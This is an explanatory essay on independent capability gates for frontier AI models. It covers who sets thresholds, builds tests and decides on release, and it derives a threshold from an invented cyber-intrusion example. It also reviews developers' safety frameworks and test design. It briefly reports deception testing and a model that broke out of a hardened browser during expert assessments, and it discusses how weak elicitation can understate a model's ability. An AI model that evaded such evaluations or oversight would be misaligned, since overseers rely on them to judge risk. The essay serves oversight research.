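# Designing capability gates for frontier AI models from outside the laboratory

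## What an independent capability gate is, and the case for and against it

A capability gate is a rule that stops the release of an AI model, or attaches conditions to it, when tests show that the model has a specified dangerous capability. Such capabilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks and automating AI research. The rule applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Today the companies that train these models mostly write their own gates. A gate is independent when a body outside the company sets the threshold, writes the tests, or does both.

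A gate has four parts. The capability threshold is a stated level of a specific ability at which a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The tests measure how close a model has come to that level. The cutoff score is the lowest test result that stops the release, and the consequence defines what stopping means in practice.

A hypothetical gate for cyberattack capability would stop a release if the model, with its safeguards off, could complete a simulated corporate network intrusion in at least 20% of attempts. The threshold is the ability to break into a company's network and complete the attack, the test is an attack on a mock network, the cutoff is 20%, and the consequence is that the model stays unreleased. "Safeguards off" means without refusals and filters, because the gate concerns what the model can do, and a refusal that an attacker can talk the model out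 of does not change that. The gate can wrongly pass a model that has the capability (a missed danger) or wrongly stop one that lacks it (a false alarm).

### Four roles

Public discussion of "third-party testing" tends to run together four jobs that different people can hold.

| Role | What it involves in the example gate | Who usually holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Naming network intrusion as the feared ability and saying how much of it is too much | The developer |
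| Building the test | Constructing the mock network, the scoring and the 20% cutoff | The developer, though some outside bodies build tests of their own |
| Running the test | Setting the safeguards-off model to work and recording how often it succeeds | The developer, often with an outside evaluator alongside |
| Deciding on release | Holding the model back, or letting it go | The developer |

The right-hand column is lopsided because developers usually set their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework, meaning the company's own policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, but the companies decided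 what to put in them. The European Union's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 also leave it to the developer to define the thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the outsider's role in similar terms. It sorts outside assessments by function: an assessor may confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods on the same question, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. An assessor doing any of these may run a test and may well build one, but the functions don't include setting the threshold or deciding on release.

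Usually the developer sets a capability threshold and an outside group checks whether the developer's models have reached it, as in a case from the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for automated AI research. As Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez also writes that Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks with internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3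 to 3 times.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that in her reading Anthropic had already crossed it. METR published its disagreement, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

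METR's role ended when it published its review. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. Two weeks later Anthropic announced that it had activated part of that policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The review may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, produced the scores and made the declaration, while METR checked the reasoning in between.

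METR is one of eight outside bodies that matter most for gates:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designs and runs tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, among other risks, in some cases before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government's testing body. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested a Claude model jointly with the British institute in 2024 under a voluntary agreement, as FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes.
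- The EU AI Office oversees the Union's rules for general-purpose models and receives the safety frameworks of developers that have signed the Code of Practice.
- METR measures how well models work autonomously and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. It took part in the evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*.
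- Transluce, a nonprofit, studies how models behave. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that appears in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, evaluates what models can do in biology.
- Irregular, a private security company, tests how well models carry out cyberattacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute has come closest to the role of independent designer. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, reports that staff had begun to identify capability thresholds of their own. They aimed to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as above it. Unlike a full gate, this plan did not attach a consequence to crossing a threshold.

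### Why separate the designer from the developer

A false alarm delays the developer's product and its revenue, while a missed danger harms other people, in the example the companies whose networks the model helps somebody break into. A developer that has to choose between a harder and an easier mock network, or interpret a score of 19%, therefore has a reason to favor the option that avoids an alarm, and it can do so without any bad faith. Anthropic has made a version of this argument about itself. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company believes its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

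This argument applies to all four roles, but least to running the test, because a fixed test and a fixed cutoff leave less discretion. Some discretion remains because the score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. A developer that stops this work early gets a reassuring score that understates the model's ability. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it judged the resulting risk to be low.

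A developer can also rewrite its own rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, was the first of the safety frameworks. It rested on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards to be in place if a model exceeded a given capability level. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and recast several former commitments as recommendations for the whole industry. It also merged two thresholds for AI research into one, set at the higher level.

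The timing of that last change is awkward. Under the lower threshold, a model able to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had promised a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Its log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026) records that on 10 February the company determined that its newest model did not cross this threshold. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. Nothing public shows that the difficulty caused the change, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks from the model anyway. But the company had withdrawn a rule just as the rule was about to bind it, and it needed no outside consent to do so.

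Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it announced version 3.0. It wrote that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would move governments and competitors to act, but governments had been slow to do so. Some of the safeguards for higher levels were also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND describes its top standard for protecting a model against theft as "currently not possible". The underlying problem is one of collective action, because a careful developer that pauses alone hands the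 lead to less careful ones.

People disagree about how much of a promise the old policy ever was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that the company was responsible for the impression of a binding vow. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Williams and Freund note that an escape clause in earlier versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also stress that the company kept its existing safeguards, and they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a pledge that nobody would keep.

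Anthropic's reasons only partly support using an outside designer. An outsider would meet the same ambiguity in the biology tests, because the weakness is in the science of evaluation. An outside rule for one company would also leave that company just as exposed to its rivals; only a rule that covers all developers addresses that. Having an outsider set the threshold does remove the developer's power to withdraw it alone. If the outsider also declares the result, the developer no longer has an incentive to keep quiet about it. The rewrite is therefore evidence about who should set thresholds and decide on release, but little evidence about who should run the tests.

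Other developers have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for a version of Anthropic's framework from before the rewrite. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for large steps like pausing development. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But the written rule matters a good deal for a gate, because outsiders can hold a developer only to what it wrote.

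Governments have a further reason to want the first two roles. The AI Security Institute argues that state evaluators can draw on national security information, and that detailed models of an attack often depend on sensitive knowledge about who might attempt it. A developer designing the example gate may not know much about the people who break into corporate networks, even if it knows its model thoroughly.

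### Why leave the design with the developer

One argument against an independent gate is that the developer knows the model best. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal ones but cannot replace them, because internal teams know their systems and how they built them in depth. The Forum represents the companies that would lose control, but its point is valid, though limited. An evaluator who gives the model poorly designed hacking tools might record a success rate of 10% where the developer's own engineers would have got 25%, and the example gate would then pass a model that it should stop.

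This argument applies to building and running tests, but much less to setting the threshold. How much intrusion capability is tolerable depends on attackers, defenders and the damage they can do or prevent, and the people who trained the model have no special insight into those. The gap in knowledge can also narrow. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, with the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that the access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although it excludes the model's architecture.

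A developer can also test throughout training, while outsiders tend to arrive at the end. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, though a standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The AI Security Institute says its most thorough tier of testing takes several weeks. Using short deadlines as an argument against outside evaluators is partly circular, since the developers set them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even with longer deadlines, though, an outsider would need access close to an employee's to follow a model through months of training. This objection applies only to running the test, not to the other roles in a gate.

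Speed is a better objection to outside design. Anthropic issued three further versions of its policy in the three months after the rewrite. The first, five weeks after the rewrite, cleared up an ambiguity that readers had found in the AI research threshold, which didn't make clear whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to the models' capabilities or to researchers' productivity. A public body that had to consult before each change would probably have taken longer, and a gate with a faulty threshold would have stayed in force meanwhile. But a developer that can quickly fix a threshold can also quickly weaken one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed, lists two thresholds that the company had updated since its previous report. An outside designer of thresholds and tests would need a way to revise them quickly without letting the developer write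 the revisions.

It is also unclear whether anyone outside the laboratories is ready. The AI Security Institute judged in its first year that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Anthropic has argued that broader outside review of its reports is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund answer that the company could help to create them by committing to use them, and that until then Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework". This shortage limits how many tests outsiders can build and run, but a smaller group of suitable people could set a threshold.

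None of these objections gives the developer much of a claim to the release decision. The developer's knowledge of its model is a reason to hear from it first, but someone else can still decide. At least one developer's chief executive now accepts this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation for frontier models that includes testing and auditing. According to Mathur's summary of the proposal in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block a release if they found its risks unacceptable.

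## Deriving a capability threshold from a feared harm

A designer derives a capability threshold by working backwards from a harm to an ability, in five steps. The designer names the harm and the people who might cause it, lists what those people have to do, finds the task that now holds them back, describes the ability that would get them past it, and decides how much added risk is tolerable. The first four steps are known as threat modelling and are mostly technical. The fifth is a value judgment, and the developers' own frameworks handle it less well than the others.

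### From a harm to an ability

The capability threshold depends on the size of the feared harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The higher weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. The example gate concerns a much smaller harm, in which a criminal group breaks into a company's network and steals or locks its data. A designer who adopted OpenAI's scale would get a different gate, perhaps one about power grids.

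A harm also has to be suitable for a gate. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria: the capability could plausibly lead to the harm, someone can measure the capability, the harm is severe, people could not already cause it with the tools of about 2021, and its effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. Measurability matters most for a gate, because a designer cannot set a cutoff for a capability that nobody can test. OpenAI keeps several worrying capabilities, including help with nuclear weapons, on a separate research list because they do not yet meet all five criteria.

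The choice of actor matters as much as the choice of harm, because advice that would greatly help a novice may be worthless to an intelligence agency. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies write detailed attack scenarios that specify the actor, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. It recommends that they then look for the bottlenecks where a model's help would make a significant difference.

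Suppose the actor in the example is a criminal group with a few moderately skilled members and no state backing. The group has to gain a foothold in the network, move from there to the machines that hold the valuable data, and finish before the defenders react. Suppose it manages the first step in 20% of attempts, the second in 5% and the third in 50%. (All the numbers for the example gate are invented.) If the steps are independent, the group succeeds in 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5% of attempts.

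A model could help with any of the three steps. If it made the foothold certain, the overall success rate would rise to 2.5%, and if it made escaping the defenders certain, the rate would rise to 1%. Making movement through the network certain would raise the rate to 10%, twenty times the original figure, so movement is the bottleneck. The calculation is crude, since in practice a clumsy intruder is also easier to detect, but it shows why a designer looks for the scarcest skill rather than the most alarming one.

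Developers' thresholds follow the same logic. Anthropic describes a model that could replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is "currently the primary barrier" to new chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI describes one that would remove "existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the general method. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

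In the example, that minimal set, and therefore the threshold, is the ability to carry out an intrusion from beginning to end without a skilled person. A model that is only good at moving through a network does not remove the shortage of experts if the group still needs one to choose targets, interpret errors and connect the stages. But this threshold can come late, because a model that masters only the middle step may already be enough for a group that can do the rest. One remedy is to add a lower, earlier threshold with lighter consequences. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added such a tier, called tracked capability levels, for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks.

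### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A designer could avoid most of this work by choosing a different kind of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the main kinds.

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. This computation is easy to measure, and so far models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model from less computation, and a very large model may be harmless. The Forum considers such thresholds useful at best as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

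A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, usually a probability combined with a severity, such as "no more than ten successful intrusions a year." It addresses what people care about. Aviation regulators set this kind of threshold when they specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, which may fail in unprecedented ways.

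A capability threshold is a compromise between a threshold on computation and one on forecast harm. It is more closely connected to harm than computation is, and an evaluator can test an ability much more easily than anyone can forecast a number of attacks. According to the Forum, this is why developers use capability thresholds most. However, these thresholds leave out context, such as who will have access to the model and how well the likely victims defend themselves.

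In its outcome-based variant, Meta names catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and assesses how far its model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios, a phrase METR quotes. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta's model may not reach the threshold, however dangerous it is, if a rival's model already offers the same help.

OpenAI has recently proposed something closer to a compute threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the main measure would be perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,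 concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity measures general ability, so a gate based on it alone would stop a model that predicts text well even if the model could not break into a network. Perplexity might still serve as a filter, which is the role the Forum gives to compute.

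These kinds of threshold can also work together. A capability threshold must be based on some limit on risk, or its level is arbitrary. In the example gate, the designer converts a risk threshold into a capability threshold.

### How much added risk is tolerable

Suppose that groups like the one in the example make 1,000 attempts a year, and 0.5% of those attempts, or 5, succeed. Suppose also that somebody with the authority to do so decides that society can tolerate 10 successes a year. That is 1% of attempts, so the success rate can double without exceeding the limit. A model that would push the rate above 1% is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

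The number 10 reflects a trade-off between added harm and the model's benefits. Nobody wants five more companies to suffer a break-in, but the same model may help defenders find their own weaknesses, and it will have many uses unrelated to security. Google DeepMind describes its judgment about acceptable risk as "balancing safety with innovation". A designer who tolerated no added risk would have to stop every model that helped an attacker at all.

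The calculation also depends on three assumptions that are easy to miss.

A model that makes attacks cheaper will probably attract more attackers. If attempts rise to 2,000 a year, the tolerable success rate is 10 divided by 2,000, or 0.5%, the same as the starting rate. The extra attempts then use up the whole allowance, even though no single attack is more likely to succeed. Attacks may also become more damaging. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both possibilities, since its definition of cyber risk includes lower barriers to entry and greater impact.

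Not every attacker will use the model. If it assists only 200 of the 1,000 attempts, the other 800 still produce 4 successes at the old rate of 0.5%. The assisted attempts can then produce 6 successes, a rate of 3%, before the total exceeds 10. The tolerable increase for attackers who use the model is therefore sixfold rather than twofold. A designer who ignores this will set the threshold too low and cause false alarms, while one who underestimates how many attackers will use the model will set it too high.

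The third assumption is the baseline, the situation the designer compares the new model with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines are fixed. Google DeepMind's levels mark what a model could do without safeguards, but when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other publicly available models can do. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, its own release adds little risk.

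The difference between a fixed and a moving baseline grows over time. Suppose each new model adds one successful intrusion a year to the previous total. Against a fixed baseline of 5, the sixth release takes the total to 11 and the gate stops it. Against a moving baseline, each release adds only 1 and passes, so after ten releases there are 15 successes a year. One reasonable defence of the moving baseline is that holding back the sixth model prevents little harm if a rival has already released its equal. That defence works for a single company that cannot control its rivals, but it is much weaker for an independent gate that covers every developer, because such a gate could have stopped the rival as well.

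### The weak link

The designer now has a limit defined in terms of real attacks, but the evaluator can measure only a model's completion rate on a mock network. Nobody can observe in advance how a new model will affect criminals' success in real attacks, so the designer asks a panel of security experts what completion rate would correspond to a doubling of that success. If the panel settles on 20%, that becomes the example gate's cutoff.

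The panel's 20% threshold depends on guesses about how the mock network differs from real ones, how many criminals could get the model to perform as well as the evaluators did, and how quickly defenders would adapt. One expert might have said 10%, because criminals can attack many companies and need only a few to be vulnerable. Another might have said 40%, because a mock network has no security staff watching it. A model that scored 25% would be stopped under the first expert's threshold but pass under the second's. More test runs would measure the score more precisely, but they would not show which expert is right.

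Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give very specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, and accepts that people may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. This is an honest response to the state of the science, but it is difficult to build a gate on it, because if nobody specifies beforehand which result counts, the developer and the gate's designer will argue about it once the result is known and the developer is waiting to release the model.

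A designer can also leave a safety margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn before a model reaches a critical level. In the example, a cautious designer might take the lowest expert answer and stop models at 10%. A designer who keeps the 20% figure has no margin and accepts a fair chance that the real limit is lower.

### How developers word their thresholds

The three developers' current thresholds specify different things. In OpenAI's, a zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owners have made difficult to attack. CB-1 and CB-2 are common labels for what Anthropic's policy calls non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons production.

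| Threshold | Actor | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, and to use it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Take the place of one of the few hundred leading specialists whom the team would otherwise need, from the design of a new weapon to its use |
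| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Not specified | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | The model itself, given tools or a broad goal | Produce zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
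| Google DeepMind, critical capability level (general definition) | Whoever appears in the path to harm | Possess the minimal capabilities needed to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path, if no safeguards are in place |

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, so the designer of a cyber gate cannot borrow one from it. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting the framework.

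The same label can also mean different things at different companies. In the wording that METR collected, Microsoft classes a model as Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI classes a model that helps novices with known weapons as High, and reserves Critical for new threats or for a model that can carry out the whole process through connected equipment. A regulator who required all developers to stop at "Critical" would therefore impose different rules on different companies.

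The most important omission from the five definitions in the table is a success rate. A criminal who can run a model a thousand times might consider an intrusion automated even if the model completes it in only 3% of attempts. The example gate does set a minimum rate, 20%, though the basis for that figure is weak.

### Where careful readers could disagree

OpenAI's Astra model shows how much room for interpretation the wording leaves. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become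 public more recently. While working on them, Astra found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control.

A strict reader could accept all of this and still deny that Astra had reached the threshold. The expert assessments covered one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" critical systems and exploits "of all severity levels". The reader could also ask how much the experts had steered the model, since the definition excludes human intervention. A more cautious reader could reply that browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software, that many other systems depend on them, and that a model able to defeat both will probably defeat much else. OpenAI took the cautious view,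 although it brought delays and stricter controls. Vague wording therefore does not always favour the developer, but it did let OpenAI choose the reading, and a company under more commercial pressure could have defended the strict one.

Whether a model meets CB-1 depends on what "significantly help" means. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this one and that the model saves even experts substantial time. Some readers will take the time savings as strong evidence, since whatever helps an expert should help a student more. Others will object that experts can use good information because they have skills that students lack, so saving experts time is little evidence of whether a novice could finish the work in a laboratory. These readers disagree about where the bottleneck lies, which a closer reading of the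 phrase cannot settle.

CB-2 is the most carefully specified of the five. Anthropic's footnotes describe the team, the number of specialists, the baseline year and the scale of the catastrophe. Even so, readers could disagree about whether a model meets the threshold if it replaces the specialist in designing and testing an agent but not in formulating it. The policy's reference to the "end-to-end" task suggests that such a model falls short, yet a team that needs a specialist for one stage instead of four is much closer to a weapon. An earlier wording, which concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, might have covered this model. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records the change and notes that Anthropic calls the new text a clarification. But a model could well be able to assist a team without being able to replace its rarest member.

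Google DeepMind's general definition requires the reader to know the paths to harm before applying it, and some of its specific levels also require an estimate of the expected harm. In the September 2025 version, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". That is a risk threshold presented as a capability threshold, and capability thresholds were supposed to avoid the difficulty of estimating expected harm.

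Google's cyber tests in early 2025 used a more concrete measure. According to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), they looked for help that would cut the overall cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold and that later revisions might reach the critical level within months. The size of the reduction depends on whose costs the evaluator counts. A professional group might save half its working time, while an amateur who could never have carried out the attack has no earlier cost to compare against.

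A number in a threshold helps only if people agree on how to measure it. Anthropic illustrates the doubled pace of progress in its AI research threshold with an example. If resources and methods together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means they improve 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic still disagreed with METR, whose estimates of the speed-up ranged from below a doubling to above it.

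### Proposals from outside the developers

In a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, Newman and colleagues argue for "intolerable risk thresholds", the points at which a severe risk would be unacceptable unless somebody adequately reduced it. They recommend specific thresholds in eight areas: cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion, deception, toxicity, discrimination, socioeconomic disruption, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They advise designers to leave adequate margins of safety and to set thresholds through deliberation among many interested groups.

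The list is much wider than any developer's. Discrimination and socioeconomic disruption usually build up across many decisions and many users, so they would probably fail OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or beyond remedy. They are also hard to test for in a single model before its release. The proposal therefore describes what people have reason to fear better than it describes what a gate can stop. Its other main idea is easier to adopt. Newman and colleagues want outsiders to help set the thresholds as well as test against them, and they do not count industry bodies funded almost entirely by frontier developers as outsiders.

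SaferAI, a French nonprofit, focuses on the weak link between test scores and harm. Its quantitative risk models for cyberattacks break an attack into steps and use expert estimates of how a model's score on a hacking benchmark would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage they cause. In the example, this would replace the panel's single answer of 20% with several estimates, each with its own range of uncertainty. These estimates are still judgments, and multiplying many of them can give a very wide range. But critics can see which estimate affects the result most and challenge it, which they can't do when a panel only announces a cutoff.

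The European Union's Code of Practice is the only one of these proposals backed by law. In the passage that METR quotes, developers that sign the Code must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be based on capabilities, though they may also use risk estimates or a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model has passed every existing threshold must define a worse level before building a model that reaches it. If the example gate's 20% were one tier and a model reached it, the developer would need another, perhaps at 60% or on a better-defended network. But because developers set their own tiers, one could comply by setting the next tier so high that it would have no effect for years.

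### Who may decide what is tolerable

In the example, somebody with authority chose 10 intrusions a year. Company officers currently make such choices. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

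One answer is that elected bodies should decide. Tolerating 10 intrusions instead of 5 lets five more companies suffer so that others can benefit from the model, and no measurement can show that this is fair. The victims have no say in a developer's internal process, but they can vote. Newman and colleagues similarly call these "risks to all of us". They note that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they want government, academia and civil society involved. Developers now accept part of the argument. According to InfoCom, OpenAI holds that society must decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, although its proposal leaves open what role governments would have. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably determine which developers have to argue for their systems' safety and which arguments are good enough.

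The other answer is that technical experts should decide. A legislator asked to choose between 5, 10 and 50 intrusions needs to know how much each figure would delay products and which defensive tools would be lost, and only specialists can estimate that. Some of the relevant facts about attackers are secret. Parliaments are also slow and tend to react strongly to the last disaster. Aviation offers some support for this view, since specialist regulators set the acceptable failure rates without a vote by passengers. But elected bodies gave those regulators their power and can take it back, and the regulators can check their judgment against decades of accident data, while AI experts currently have neither such a mandate nor such data.

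One compromise is for an elected body to choose the limit of ten intrusions a year and for experts to derive the 1% and the 20%. This is better than leaving both tasks to either group, but it doesn't fully separate them. When the experts' answers range from 10% to 40%, whoever picks the cutoff also decides how much risk to accept, because a lower cutoff protects potential victims and a higher one protects the developer's release. An elected body that wants to keep control of that decision must also specify how much risk it will accept. It could, for instance, require a cutoff at which the experts see no more than a one in ten chance that intrusions would exceed ten a year.

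## Building tests that show whether a model has the capability

The example gate has a threshold and a cutoff of 20%, but so far it has no test to produce the score. A model that completes a task can certainly do that task, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have had the wrong tools, too little time or a badly worded instruction. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Because a gate releases models when their scores are low, much of the work of building a test is ruling out the other explanations for a failure.

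### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test is a question set, in which the model answers a fixed list of questions and a computer marks the answers. A long expert-graded task asks for a complete piece of work, such as a laboratory plan, which specialists grade against a rubric that gives explicit criteria for each scoring level. In an agent task, the model acts inside a simulated environment, often for hours, running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step. The mock network in the example, which security specialists would call a cyber range, is one such environment. A controlled trial gives a model to some randomly chosen people and only the usual tools to others, then compares how well the two groups do. Only this last test directly measures uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools already available.

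| Kind of test | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low once the questions exist | Measures knowledge, which may not carry over into action |
| Long expert-graded task | Specialists' time for every answer | Graders can disagree, and a convincing plan may fail when somebody tries it |
| Agent task | Months to build, then up to hundreds of dollars per attempt | The simulation leaves out parts of the real world |
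| Controlled trial | Months of work with many participants | Newer models may be available before the results are |

A designer can save money by using cheap tests to decide which models need expensive ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers do this. They first compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant question sets, they may stop testing. Otherwise, they test for the specific skills that experts regard as bottlenecks. If the model has those skills, they simulate a large part of an attack from beginning to end.

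The Forum also notes that this screening can miss a model that gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while scoring no better than its predecessors on standard questions. An independent designer who uses question sets as a filter therefore needs a rule that sends any model with a new kind of ability straight to the agent tasks.

### Validity and human baselines

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results carry over to real conditions. *Best Practice* reports that the European Union's Code of Practice requires evidence of external validity. The guide is written for outside evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

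In the example, a range that starts the model inside the network doesn't test the criminal group's first step, gaining a foothold, and a range without defenders doesn't test whether the model can finish before they stop it. A model could score 100% on a range with both omissions and still be unable to carry out the intrusion the threshold describes.

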